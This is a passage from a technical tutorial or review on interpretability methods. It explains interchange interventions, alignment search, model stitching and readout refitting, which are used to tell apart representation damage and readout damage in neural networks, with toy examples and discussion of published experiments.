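The theory's method for translating hidden states supports the same conclusion, since it assigns a state its value from the inputs that produce it, before checking any effects. In the OR network, the first site is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ, so the assignment works. In the x₁ network, the site is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, whether x₂ is 0 or 1. The variable p has different values in these two cases, so the method cannot assign the state a single value.

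Suppose the network also had a second output that gave the value of p directly from the same site. Lowering the threshold for y would leave this output correct on every input. The critic would then have to say either that the site lacks p, even though the output read from it still correctly shows whether x₁ and x₂ differ, or that the site holds p for one output but not the other. The latter comes close to conceding the point, since it places the fault in the link between the site and y.

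The objection is stronger against a readout that ignores the first site completely, because p can then be decoded but doesn't affect the output, like h₃ in network B. In the OR network, p does affect the output when x₃ is 0 but not when x₃ is 1, which is the reverse of the algorithm's pattern. Whichever wording we choose, changing one threshold fixes the OR network, while no new readout fixes the x₁ network.

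### Full accuracy without the intended variables

Perfect accuracy does not show causal alignment either. The task above has a second solution, because (x₁ XOR x₂) AND x₃ always equals (x₁ AND x₃) XOR (x₂ AND x₃). A network that stores x₁ AND x₃ at one site and x₂ AND x₃ at another, and outputs 1 when the two values differ, is right on all eight inputs. But it does not represent p, because when x₃ is 0 both sites are 0, whether or not x₁ and x₂ differ.

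Here an interchange intervention can detect what accuracy does not. When the source has x₃ = 0 and the base has x₃ = 1, the algorithm's answer after the swap is the source's value of p. But all four such sources produce the same representation, so the network's output cannot vary with p. The network must be wrong on half of these 16 pairs, which limits its IIA to 56 out of 64, or 87.5 per cent, under any alignment map.

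*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in 50 trained image classifiers. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. The first digit, called the pointer, selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The task is to classify whether the selected digit is large. Within each classifier, a separate small network reduces each digit to a single bit, and a final stage computes the answer from these bits.

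In the intended algorithm, each bit encodes a digit's size, which the network has to determine from the digit's shape. But in the images used to measure accuracy, every large digit is red and every small one is green, so a bit that encodes colour has the same values as one that encodes size. The researchers edited the images by recolouring digits or replacing them with digits of the other size, with up to two such changes at a time. They compared each network's output with the intended algorithm's prediction.

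| Networks | Number | Accuracy | What the bits report | Edits that the intended algorithm mispredicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with ink that always matched size | 5 | 100.0% | colour | 52% |
| Trained with ink that matched 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | mostly size | 6% |
| Trained with ink that matched 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | size | 1% |
| Trained to report assigned mixtures of size and colour | 20 | 99.0% | the assigned mixtures | 33% |
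| Built to bypass the pointer's bit | 10 | 100.0% | size for the pointer, colour for the others | 52% |

All 50 networks are at least 97.6 per cent accurate on the test images, but the intended algorithm mispredicts the results of 1 to 52 per cent of the edits, depending on the network. The rate is 52 per cent for the 15 networks whose answers follow colour. These networks also have the highest accuracy, because colour always indicates the correct answer in the test images.

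More test images of the same kind would not help an observer choose between algorithms that fit all the observations. If two such algorithms disagree on a share d of the interventions, any single set of predictions must be wrong about at least one of them on a share of at least d/2. From this, Khanzadeh and colleagues calculate that any algorithm an observer chooses will mispredict at least 36 per cent of the edits for some network that fits the observations. Images of a different kind do help. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 images with matching ink disagreed with the size rule on half of all single edits, but this fell to 3 per cent when one digit in ten had the other colour.

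That last result also limits what we can conclude from the 52 per cent. An edited image is still an input, so a sceptic could say that the colour-reading networks are simply inaccurate on green sevens and red threes, which a broader accuracy test would have revealed.

The ten bypass networks are harder to dismiss. The researchers trained the pointer's bit to encode the pointer's size, and it does so correctly for 99.0 per cent of digits in the unexpected colour, so a probe would find the intended variable there. But the final stage never receives this bit. It gets its information about the pointer from a separate encoder that follows colour. On every image edit tested, these networks behave exactly like an algorithm that reads colour through the pointer's bit. Only an intervention inside the network reveals the difference, because flipping the bit never changes the output. The OR network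 is nearly the opposite case, since it uses p and gets half of its answers wrong.

Even internal interventions can miss the bypass if the experimenter chooses them badly. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with 64 candidate algorithms, one for each combination of what the three bits might encode. Their procedure repeatedly picks the least demanding intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs, runs it on the network and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong output. It stops when no permitted intervention separates those that remain. If the true algorithm is among the 64, those left at the end are guaranteed to predict the result of every permitted intervention correctly. With image edits of up to two changes, the procedure never needed more than six interventions.

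None of the 64 candidates is true of the bypass networks when internal interventions are included. All of them predict that flipping the pointer's bit will make the network select the other digit, so testing that prediction would not help the procedure choose between them. The procedure sometimes flips the bit anyway, as an easy way to test the effect of the unselected digit. The output stays the same because the network ignores the bit, but the procedure discards candidates as if the result were evidence about the other digit. With up to two changes allowed, all its conclusions about the bypass networks were wrong. Twenty further interventions chosen at random contradicted 93 per cent of those conclusions.

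These networks are artificial, and each has one known unit per digit, so the researchers did not have to search for an alignment. In a language model, a variable may be spread over thousands of units, so an experimenter would have to learn the alignment map first, and a bad map could produce the same lack of effect as a real bypass.

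## Tests that tell representation damage from readout damage

A swap can fail because the network has lost the variable, moved it elsewhere, or kept it in place while the later layers stopped using it correctly, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. Six tests help separate these cases. Each changes part of the experiment, such as the alignment map, the readout or the algorithm's output rule, and keeps another part fixed. The XOR-AND task is convenient for trying them because we already know that the OR network has p but reads it out incorrectly, while the x₁ network has lost p.

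### Rerunning the old swaps

Before damaging the network, the experimenter learns an alignment map on it and measures IIA on held-out pairs of inputs. After the damage, the experimenter measures IIA again with the same map and pairs. If IIA is as high as before, the variable is still in the same place and the later layers still use it as the algorithm predicts.

A lower score is harder to interpret. IIA for p falls in both damaged networks, and it falls further in the OR network, which still has p. It can also fall in a network that makes no mistakes. If further training exchanges the places of p and q, the network still gets all eight inputs right because the readout adds the two values. But interventions using the old map now swap q while the algorithm swaps p, so the network and the algorithm agree on 40 of the 64 pairs, or 62.5 per cent. Learning a new map would locate p at its new site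 and give a score of 100 per cent.

So a new map is worth learning as well, but only after running the old one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used only separately learned maps when it compared two post-training checkpoints of a language model. The variable was the carry into the tens or hundreds column of a four-digit problem. Boundless DAS, trained afresh on each checkpoint, scored 1.6 per cent on one (1 of 64 held-out pairs) and 12.5 per cent on the other (8 of 64). Neither score is high enough to serve as a reference, so these results can't show that post-training moved or removed the carry. The model may never have stored it in a form that a rotation can isolate.

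A new map can also score too high, because its training rewards any subspace that produces the desired output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of each learned swap with that of replacing the whole state at the same site. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares the learned subspace with a random subspace and a "leakage" baseline, and counts only the margin by which it beats them.

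### Refitting the readout

This test replaces the suspect part of the network:

1. Freeze the damaged network up to the site.
2. Train a new readout of limited capacity on the frozen representations of ordinary inputs, with the correct answers as labels.
3. Measure its accuracy on inputs that it has not seen.
4. Run the old swaps again, with the new readout in place of the damaged one.

The new readout must be trained without swapped states, or it could learn the answers to the test. In the XOR-AND task, refitting the readout this way completely repairs the OR network but does not improve the x₁ network.

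Step 4 matters because a network can regain its accuracy without regaining the variable. Suppose the damage leaves the network holding the raw inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, with x₁ at the site where p used to be. A non-linear readout can then compute the XOR and get all eight inputs right. But a swap at p's old site replaces only x₁ and leaves x₂ from the base input, so the result matches the algorithm on only 75 per cent of pairs.

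If accuracy and IIA both recover, the site carries the variable in a form that the new readout can use. If neither recovers, the variable may be gone, but the refit may also have failed because some other variable is missing or because the code is too complicated for the chosen readout. Running the same refit on the intact network helps check for an unsuitable readout, since such a readout would fail there too.

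### What a new readout can compute for itself

The main weakness of refitting is that a strong readout can rebuild a variable that the network no longer computes. The XOR-AND task is small enough to calculate how far this goes:

| Representation given to the new readout | Best linear threshold | Best non-linear readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p and q | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| x₁ and x₃, as in the x₁ network | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
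| Raw inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The rule "x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ is at least 3" is wrong on only one of the eight inputs, (1, 1, 1), so a linear readout of the raw inputs can reach 87.5 per cent accuracy. A linear refit with the same accuracy is therefore no evidence for p. A non-linear refit isn't evidence for p even at 100 per cent.

Swaps do not always expose this. If the experimenter treats x₁ and x₂ together as the site for p and swaps both, the non-linear readout computes p from the source's inputs, and its output matches the algorithm's every time. Geiger and colleagues' BERT experiment had the same ambiguity, since the subspace that behaved like an entailment relation turned out to hold the two words.

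The obvious control is to limit the new readout's capacity to that of the part it replaces. The experimenter should also fit the new readout directly to the inputs to find the score it can reach without the network. For the OR network, this means replacing one threshold with another and comparing 100 per cent with 87.5 per cent.

Even a linear readout can mislead, because the layers beneath it may make the inputs linearly separable by chance. A layer of a few dozen ReLU units with random weights and biases will usually turn the eight inputs into vectors that a linear threshold can separate perfectly. The experimenter should therefore repeat the refit on an untrained network of the same architecture. If the untrained network scores as well as the damaged one, the refit shows only that the readout's inputs contain enough information to solve the task.

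This comparison still doesn't account for what a network learns from training on almost any data, such as useful features of images or text. A stricter comparison uses a network that learned something else but never learned the task. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* found that networks trained with coarse labels, or with no labels, produced representations that later layers from a differently trained network could use. So a damaged network has to outperform this second network too before its refit is much evidence of what it learned from the task.

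### Changing the algorithm's output rule

An experimenter can also revise the algorithm instead of the network, keeping the same variables and alignment map. The experimenter uses half of the swaps to find the rule that best predicts the network's output from the variable values, then tests that rule on the other half. The OR network passes with OR as the new rule, but the x₁ network fails with every rule.

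Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes a comparable case in undamaged networks. Small recurrent networks were trained to view between 1 and 20 objects and then produce a number of responses that depended on the task. In the basic task, the number of responses equals the number of objects. In the "Modulo" task, it is the remainder after dividing the number of objects by 4, and in the "Rounding" task it is the nearest multiple of 3. A perfect Modulo network would be right for only three of the twenty quantities if judged by the basic rule, and a perfect Rounding network for six. DAS could align all three kinds of network with an algorithm that has a single number variable, using the appropriate output rule for each task.

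This doesn't mean that the Modulo network stores the number of objects. It can solve its task by storing only the remainder, which is the same for 3 and 7, and no swap judged by its responses would show whether it stores the number or only the remainder. As with the network whose site for q was stuck at 1, a revised rule tests a variable only as far as the rule uses it. A pass is therefore evidence for a variable only if the revised output changes with that variable.

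### Borrowing working later layers

Instead of training a new readout, the experimenter can feed the damaged network's representation into later layers that already work. Model stitching does this. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) writes the stitched network as

g_receiver ∘ T ∘ h_source,

where T is the connecting layer between the source network and the receiver.

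The best receiver is often a copy of the same network from before the damage, because T can then pass the vector along unchanged. No component needs training, so none can learn to compute p. In the toy case, exchanging the halves in both directions shows which half is damaged. The OR network's representation is right on all eight inputs with the intact readout, while the intact representation is right on only four with the OR readout. The x₁ network's representation is still wrong on two inputs with the intact readout, but its readout is right on all eight with the intact representation.

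Further training can change a representation and its readout together. The new halves then work with each other but not with the old ones, so both exchanges fail even though the network has lost nothing. To allow for this, the experimenter can train T, usually until the stitched network gives the right outputs. Experimenters usually measure the result by the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error. A small penalty suggests that the representation contains what the receiver needs.

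But training T on outputs makes it part of a new readout, which brings back the old confound. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that convolutional stitches between small image networks could be highly accurate even when they joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that such stitches produce similar results through representations different from those the receiver normally gets. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the related objection that success in this forward direction can hide differences in the inputs that lead to a given representation. The controls for a refitted readout therefore apply here too, with the untrained network and the network that never learned the task each used in turn as the source.

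Grant's Model Alignment Search (MAS) is a more restrictive kind of transfer. It learns a rotation for each network, with a scale factor, and exchanges only an aligned subspace:

h′ = R_T⁻¹( (I − M) R_T h_T(b) + M R_S h_S(s) ).

This test uses the DAS swap, taking the source vector from network S and the base vector from network T. Training uses swaps in both directions between the networks and within each one. Grant reports the score for the worst direction.

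In the basic counting task, MAS and DAS needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour of networks with 128-dimensional states, while ordinary stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2. Grant gives two reasons for this. Stitching replaces the receiver's entire vector, so T only has to produce one suitable vector for each behaviour and can ignore the natural variation among the receiver's states. Stitching can also use directions in the source that have no effect on the source's own behaviour.

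That last freedom helps when the source's readout is broken, because the surviving variable may well lie in directions that the readout ignores, and the test is meant to find it there. MAS, by contrast, also trains on swaps into the source, for which a broken readout would produce the wrong outputs. Grant's closest experiment uses a variant designed for comparisons with brains, where researchers can record activity but cannot intervene. Training only on the accessible network's behaviour did not produce rotations that worked in the other direction. Results improved when Grant added a second objective that pulls each swapped vector towards a recorded vector with the variable values predicted by the algorithm. A researcher could try the same method on a damaged network, using its recorded states and ignoring its outputs.

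A failed transfer is weak evidence that a network has lost a variable. DAS identified a number variable in each of the basic, Modulo and Rounding networks, but MAS transferred it poorly between networks trained on different tasks because they encode numbers differently. Transfer between the recurrent networks and transformers also failed, although both solved the basic task. Grant points to earlier work showing that transformers recompute the number from the preceding tokens at each step, so replacing one hidden state does not have the same effect as in a recurrent network.

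### Measuring a later internal variable

All the tests so far measure a swap's effect on an output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also defines success by the output. If the algorithm has another variable between the swapped one and the output, the experimenter can measure the swap's effect on that variable instead.

Suppose the XOR-AND network computes r = p AND q at a separate site and then copies r to the output. Consider two versions of this network in which a fault fixes the output at 0. The first computes p correctly, and the second carries x₁ in place of p. Both always answer 0, so both have 75 per cent accuracy and 75 per cent IIA for p, and no test of their outputs can tell them apart. But if the experimenter swaps p and reads r, the first network agrees with the algorithm on all 64 pairs and the second on 48. In the first network, p evidently still reaches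 r and has the correct effect there, so the fault lies after r.

This works only if the experimenter knows how to read r. In the toy network, r is a single number. In a trained network, the experimenter should choose the mapping from activations to r before the damage and keep it unchanged, because a strong probe trained afterwards could compute r from the raw inputs, as a strong readout could.

The experimenter can also use Grant's recorded vectors to judge the result of the swap, by comparing the whole later state with states that the network reaches on ordinary inputs with the same values of p and q. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes swaps that produce the right decision through later computation that never occurs when the network reaches that decision naturally. A later state far from any natural one would be a sign of this problem, which neither the output nor r alone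 would reveal.

### Finding the inputs where swaps succeed

An average IIA of 75 per cent could come from random failures on all kinds of input, or from perfect success on some inputs and complete failure on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs to find out which. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
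2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions and for every variable. Then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, to check that the division isn't an accident of the sample.

They first tried this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, which they had trained to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ with 99.7 per cent accuracy. Each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ is true for half of the inputs. DAS found a subspace at a site in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, but IIA was only about 78 per cent. The procedure split the inputs according to whether o₁ AND o₂ was true. Swaps worked within each bucket but mostly failed between buckets.

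If the site actually holds o₃, a swap fails only when the source's o₃ is false and the two inputs differ in o₁ AND o₂. The chance of that is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, so IIA should be about 81 per cent, close to the figure Li and colleagues found. The average score did not reveal this specific error in the alignment. They then applied the procedure again to o₁ AND o₂, and recovered the whole algorithm from the output back to its components.

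In pretrained models the buckets were also easy to describe. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to retrieve items from a list of ten groups, and the hypothesis was that it looks them up by position. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were interchangeable. The bucket where swaps worked consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last, while swaps failed for questions about the middle groups. The model answered over 98 per cent of the questions correctly, so the failed swaps reflect a gap in the explanation rather than poor performance.

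A good score within a bucket can be trivial, though. Li and colleagues also looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect on the answer would pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general.

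The two damaged XOR-AND networks show how to use buckets for diagnosis. The OR network answers four inputs correctly, and among these, swaps succeed only between inputs with the same p and q, where swapping changes nothing. In the x₁ network, every swap succeeds among the four inputs with x₂ = 0, even though p takes both values there. x₁ equals p on exactly these inputs, so the bucket shows that the site now holds x₁. Every swap also succeeds among the inputs with x₃ = 0, but the correct answer there is always 0, so these successes are not evidence about p.

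Keeping only correct answers suits Li and colleagues' purpose of separating a faulty explanation from a faulty model. Someone studying damage also needs the wrong answers. They could form the buckets from inputs that the network answered correctly before the damage, then check which pairs are no longer interchangeable after it.

### Where to swap and where to cut

The result of a swap depends heavily on the site. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, measured this with a task in which GPT-2 small has to pick the right name. After "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave the ball to", it should prefer "Anna" to "Tom". In the published account of how the model does this, "name-mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "subject-inhibition" heads before them steer them away from the repeated name. (A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer.)

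Senthil Kumar's method trains a small add-on to the model while removing connections, until the behaviour runs through as few of them as possible. The experiment compared this condensed circuit with a circuit of similar accuracy found in the original weights, and with the unmodified model:

| Swapped variable | Condensed circuit | Circuit in the original weights | Unmodified model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
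| Output, at the name-mover heads | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Intermediate, at the subject-inhibition heads | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Intermediate, random connections instead | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The three are practically indistinguishable right next to the output but differ by almost 30 points one step earlier. A swap right next to the output mostly transfers an answer the network has already computed, much as swapping the whole state does.

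The intermediate score of 0.645 comes from an undamaged model that gets about 98 per cent of these prompts right. The score may reflect other routes by which the base prompt's information bypasses the swapped heads, but an experimenter who saw it only after fine-tuning or pruning might easily mistake it for damage. Senthil Kumar notes that circuit size may affect the comparison, and a check partly supports this. When the original-weights circuit was cut to the condensed circuit's size, it stopped working in two of three runs. In the third, its intermediate score was 0.845, against 0.965 for the condensed circuit. Matching the sizes considerably reduced the difference between the circuits, but a single run is weak evidence.

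Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, offer some guidance on where the readout might begin in language models more generally. They tested three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Four months from May is". To change the input month at a given layer, they subtracted the old month's average activation from the new month's and added the difference to the activation at the month's token. To change the answer directly, they made the same kind of edit at the last token, using average activations over prompts that led the model to predict each month.

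Edits to the input had most of their effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and edits to the answer in roughly the last third. Editing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same pattern, as did tasks about days of the week and clock times. A natural place to cut the network is therefore near the two-thirds point. Swaps of an input-related variable at its own token belong before that point, and a refit that tests for the finished answer belongs after it.

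The last third of the layers may do more than read out the answer. The two kinds of edit act on different tokens, so the change may mark the depth by which attention has copied the necessary information to the last position. After that, editing the month's token would do little even if the later layers still had calculations to perform. The edits also add average differences rather than swap the variables of a specified algorithm, and the tasks are all simple calendar or clock arithmetic. An experimenter should locate the change in the model and task being studied, and try cuts on both sides of it. Position matters as well as depth. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), the swaps covered only the parts of the image grid that contained the plotted dots.

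Haim and McNamee's late edits worked when they changed only the direction of the vector, and had almost no effect when they changed only its length. The unembedding explains this for the final vector. If we ignore bias terms, multiplying that vector by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number, which changes the model's confidence but not its top answer. So a change in length just before the output doesn't reduce accuracy, even though it is by definition damage to the representation.

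### Combining the results

No single test is conclusive, but some combinations are fairly informative. Except where noted, the table applies to cases where the same tests succeeded on the intact network.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Old swaps still succeed, but accuracy has fallen | This variable is in place and in use on the tested pairs; look at other variables and inputs |
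| Old swaps fail, but succeed through the pre-damage later layers | Readout damage |
| Old swaps fail, but succeed through a limited refit that beats all its controls | Readout damage, with the variable still at its old site |
| Old map fails even after a refit, but a new map succeeds and beats its controls | The variable has moved or changed its code |
| Refit restores accuracy, but swaps still fail | The new readout may be computing the answer from other information |
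| Refit succeeds equally well on an untrained network | No diagnosis |
| A new output rule fits, and its output changes with every variable | Readout damage |
| A swap has the right effect on a later variable but not on the output | A fault after the later variable |
| Swaps succeed only in a region where the variable varies and affects the answer | The site holds something that matches the variable only in that region |
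| Old map, new map, limited refit and pre-damage later layers all fail | Representation damage at this site, unless the variable survives in a code that these tests cannot read |
| Swaps succeed beside the output but often fail at an earlier site, as they did before the damage | An incomplete hypothesis or a parallel route, not new damage |

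## Interchange results for wrong answers and pruned networks

Few researchers have run interchange interventions on networks that fail at their task. In 2023 Wu and colleagues tried them on questions that the language model Alpaca had answered wrongly. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) compared image classifiers before and after pruning, which removes some of a network's units. The scores in both studies depend heavily on how the interventions were set up, although they look like evidence about surviving causal structure.

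### The price-tagging experiment

The prompt in the Alpaca study gives a price range and an amount, and tells the model to say yes only if the amount is within the range. For the range $1.30 to $8.55, the right answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Wu and colleagues kept the width of the range between $2.50 and $7.50, because at other widths Alpaca made so many errors that there was too little correct behaviour to explain. At the widths they used, it was right 85 per cent of the time.

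They proposed four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- **Lower bound.** One true-or-false variable records whether the amount is above the lower bound. The output step checks the upper bound.
- **Both bounds.** Two such variables record the two comparisons, and the output is yes if both are true.
- **Midpoint.** The variable is the middle of the range. The output is yes if the amount is no further from it than half the range's width.
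- **Whole range.** A single variable holds both bounds, and the output step compares the amount with them.

The experimenters then used Boundless DAS to search for the variables at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at each token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Algorithm | Best IIA at any site | IIA with a random rotation |
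| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The midpoint and whole-range algorithms have higher baselines because swaps change their predicted answer less often, so a swap with little effect on the model matches the prediction more often. The raw scores therefore understate the gap between these algorithms and the two boundary algorithms. The midpoint and whole-range algorithms cover 40 and 48 per cent of the distance from their baseline to the task accuracy of 0.85, while the boundary algorithms cover all of it. The boundary scores are also concentrated at a few sites, around layer 10 just after the amount and later at the last token. This suggests that the model makes the comparisons at the first site and copies the results to the second.

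Wu and colleagues also kept the alignment they had learned for both bounds but changed the prompt to ask for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The best IIA was 0.83, with a task accuracy of 0.84. Across all sites, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.87, and excluding the top three layers at the last token raised the correlation to 0.92. So the variables mostly stayed in place when the answer words changed, and much of the difference was right next to the output.

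### Swaps on inputs that Alpaca gets wrong

Wu and colleagues ran the both-bounds swaps on 1,000 examples that Alpaca gets wrong. The best IIA was 0.71, and the scores across sites had a correlation of 0.84 with the original ones. On examples that Alpaca gets right, the best IIA was 0.88 and the correlation was 0.99.

The paper concludes that the model seems to process the wrong cases with the same internal mechanism as the right ones, and that it may be narrowly missing the right output. It also notes that low task performance can come from a poor method of generating answers or from rigid scoring, in which case at least some of the errors would arise in the readout.

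The obvious attraction of this result is the contrast between 0.71 and 0. But 0 is the wrong number to compare it with. The task has two answers, so if the model's answer is wrong, it is the answer that the algorithm would give if a swap flipped its output. Suppose a swap has no effect on the network at all:

| Ordinary answer to the base | Algorithm's answer after the swap | What the network must do to agree | Score of a swap with no effect |
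| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Stays the same | Keep its answer | Success |
| Right | Flips | Change its answer | Failure |
| Wrong | Stays the same | Change its answer | Failure |
| Wrong | Flips | Keep its answer | Success |

If the swap flips the algorithm's answer in a share φ of cases, a swap with no effect therefore scores 1 − φ on right bases and φ on wrong ones (provided the model always answers yes or no). With bases of both kinds, and flips equally common among them, its score is

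accuracy × (1 − φ) + (1 − accuracy) × φ.

An accuracy of 0.85 and a score of 0.50 give φ = 0.5. So if random rotations mostly leave Alpaca's answer unchanged, about half of the both-bounds swaps in the main experiment flipped the prediction. If the wrong examples had the same flip rate, 0.50 would be the right baseline for them too, and 0.71 would be clearly above it.

But the wrong examples need not have the same flip rate. Suppose they all have amounts just below the lower bound, so the right answer is no but Alpaca outputs yes, and suppose 70 per cent of the sources have amounts above their own lower bounds. Swapping in the lower-bound variable from one of these sources makes the algorithm output yes, which is already Alpaca's output. A swap with no effect on Alpaca would then score 70 per cent, almost exactly the reported 0.71. Since 0.71 is the best score at any site, it cannot be lower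 than the score at a site where swaps do nothing.

A common precaution makes this worse. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports success rates only for interventions that change the output label. If we apply that rule to the predicted label, a swap with no effect scores 0 on bases the network gets right, as intended, but 100 per cent on bases it gets wrong. For wrong bases, the informative swaps are those that leave the algorithm's answer the same, because they are the only ones where the network has to change its answer to succeed.

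The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence than the 0.71. If swaps did nothing anywhere, scores would differ between sites only by noise and could not follow the original pattern. Sites that scored well in the main experiment evidently tend to score better on the wrong examples too, so information from the source still affects the answer at roughly the same places, usually in the predicted direction. The size of this effect is unclear without the flip rate or the score at a site where swaps have no effect. The original experiment had a suitable control site, the token before the first digit of the amount, whose score on the wrong examples would be a useful baseline.

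### Which of the two inputs was wrong

Even a large effect would need careful interpretation, because each swap has two inputs and Wu and colleagues do not say which of them Alpaca got wrong. The scores are consistent with more than one way of sorting the pairs. If they sorted pairs by only one input, the full test set should score about 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.71, or 0.855, which is close to the 0.86 they found. If both inputs had to be right in one set and both wrong in the other, the remaining mixed pairs would need to score about 0.82, which is also plausible.

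A swap can repair a bad state in the base, as it did in network A. If the base was wrong and the source right, a successful swap shows that the later layers can use a good value, but not that the base's own value was good.

To test whether an input that the network answers wrongly still produces the correct intermediate variable, the experimenter should use that input as the source and choose bases that the network answers correctly. For example, Alpaca might wrongly say yes to an amount of $3.45 when the range starts at $3.50. The experimenter would then insert the lower-bound variable from this input into a base that meets both conditions. If the answer changes to no, the variable was correct, so the mistake arose from the other variable or from the later layers. If the answer stays yes, the stored comparison is probably wrong, or too weak to affect the output. A swap with no effect scores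 1 − φ in this version, so the experimenter should look at the swaps that flip the prediction.

The reverse experiment uses the input that the network gets wrong as the base. It helps to locate the fault if the source has the same value of the variable, so that the algorithm's answer does not change. If the interchange corrects the network's answer, the base had stored that value wrongly or too weakly. If the answer stays wrong, the fault is more likely to be elsewhere.

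The "narrowly missing" explanation fits several of these outcomes. A comparison that narrowly comes out wrong is representation damage if the cut comes after the comparison. A correct comparison that is slightly too weak to change the final answer is a mismatch between representation and readout. Either could produce an IIA of 0.71 and a familiar pattern of sites. Wu and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that Alpaca handles its wrong cases by an unrelated mechanism, but it doesn't show that the correct variables were present in those cases.

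### Pruned networks compared with their originals

Asiaee's experiments study whole pruned networks. The pruning method, Causal Mechanism Reduction, replaces each removed unit with a constant or a weighted sum of retained units. Later layers can absorb either replacement into their weights and biases, so the result is an ordinary smaller network. The main version scores each unit by the variance of its activation times the squared length of its outgoing weight vector, and removes the units with the lowest scores.

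IIA means something different here than in the Alpaca study. The pruned network serves as the high-level model, and the original is the network under test. For each swap, the experimenter takes two inputs and, in both networks, copies the activations of a random half of the retained units from one input's run to the other's. The swap succeeds if both networks then predict the same class. Each retained unit corresponds to itself, so the test needs no learned alignment map, which could produce agreement merely by being flexible. But the test doesn't compare the network with any algorithm for the task, so an unpruned network would score 100 per cent against itself however it worked.

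Accuracy and IIA fall together across three pruned versions of ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier. Their accuracies are 0.670, 0.534 and 0.284, and the corresponding IIAs are 0.628, 0.369 and 0.159.

Much of this fall in agreement would happen without any swap, so it does not by itself show that structure disappears along with accuracy. If the original network is right on, say, 90 per cent of images, a pruned version that is right on 28.4 per cent must disagree with it on at least 61.6 per cent of ordinary images. The pruned network's later layers also produce its answers after a swap, so we would expect low agreement whether pruning had damaged the representation or only the way later layers use it.

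Fine-tuning does not separate these possibilities either. Asiaee pruned DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, until its accuracy was near chance, and fine-tuning then rescued it. But fine-tuning also rescued networks that Asiaee had pruned at random, so it may rebuild lost structure rather than reconnect surviving structure to the output. The recovery is not evidence that the units Asiaee chose to keep had preserved the structure. A stricter test would freeze the representation and refit only the readout, with the randomly pruned networks as a control.

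### A bound from margins

Asiaee also proves a condition under which a pruned network must agree with its original. If pruning changes no logit by more than ε, the highest logit can fall by at most ε and any other can rise by at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε. The top class therefore stays the same if the original margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, is larger than 2ε.

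Two networks can therefore disagree after a swap only if the margin was small or some logit changed a lot. Adding the two probabilities gives

1 − IIA ≤ Pr[m ≤ 2ε] + D/ε².

Here m is the original network's margin after the swap, and D is the squared change in the logits, summed over the classes and averaged over all swaps. The second term comes from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with average D exceeds ε² with probability at most D/ε². The bound holds for every positive ε, so ε can be chosen to make it as tight as possible. If every margin is at least γ, the bound simplifies to 1 − IIA ≤ 4D/γ². For example, with γ = 2 and D = 0.04, IIA must be at least 96 per cent.

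The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a large D does not imply different predictions. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, makes D very large and the bound uninformative but changes no prediction. The guarantee also concerns only agreement between two networks, so it cannot show that either one follows a proposed algorithm.

Still, it helps to explain why IIA can fall when accuracy does not. Consider pruning just before the final linear classifier, with each removed unit replaced by its average. On a swap with base b, the retained units have the same values in both networks, so their contributions cancel, and the difference between the logits is

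z_pruned − z_original = W_S (c − a_S(b)),

where a_S(b) are the removed units' values on the base, c their averages, and W_S the weights from them to the logits. The source does not appear. The swap makes the error no larger than it is on the same input in an ordinary run, so any extra disagreement must come from smaller margins. A mixture of two images' activations often gives two classes similar scores, and then the same error is enough to change the winner.

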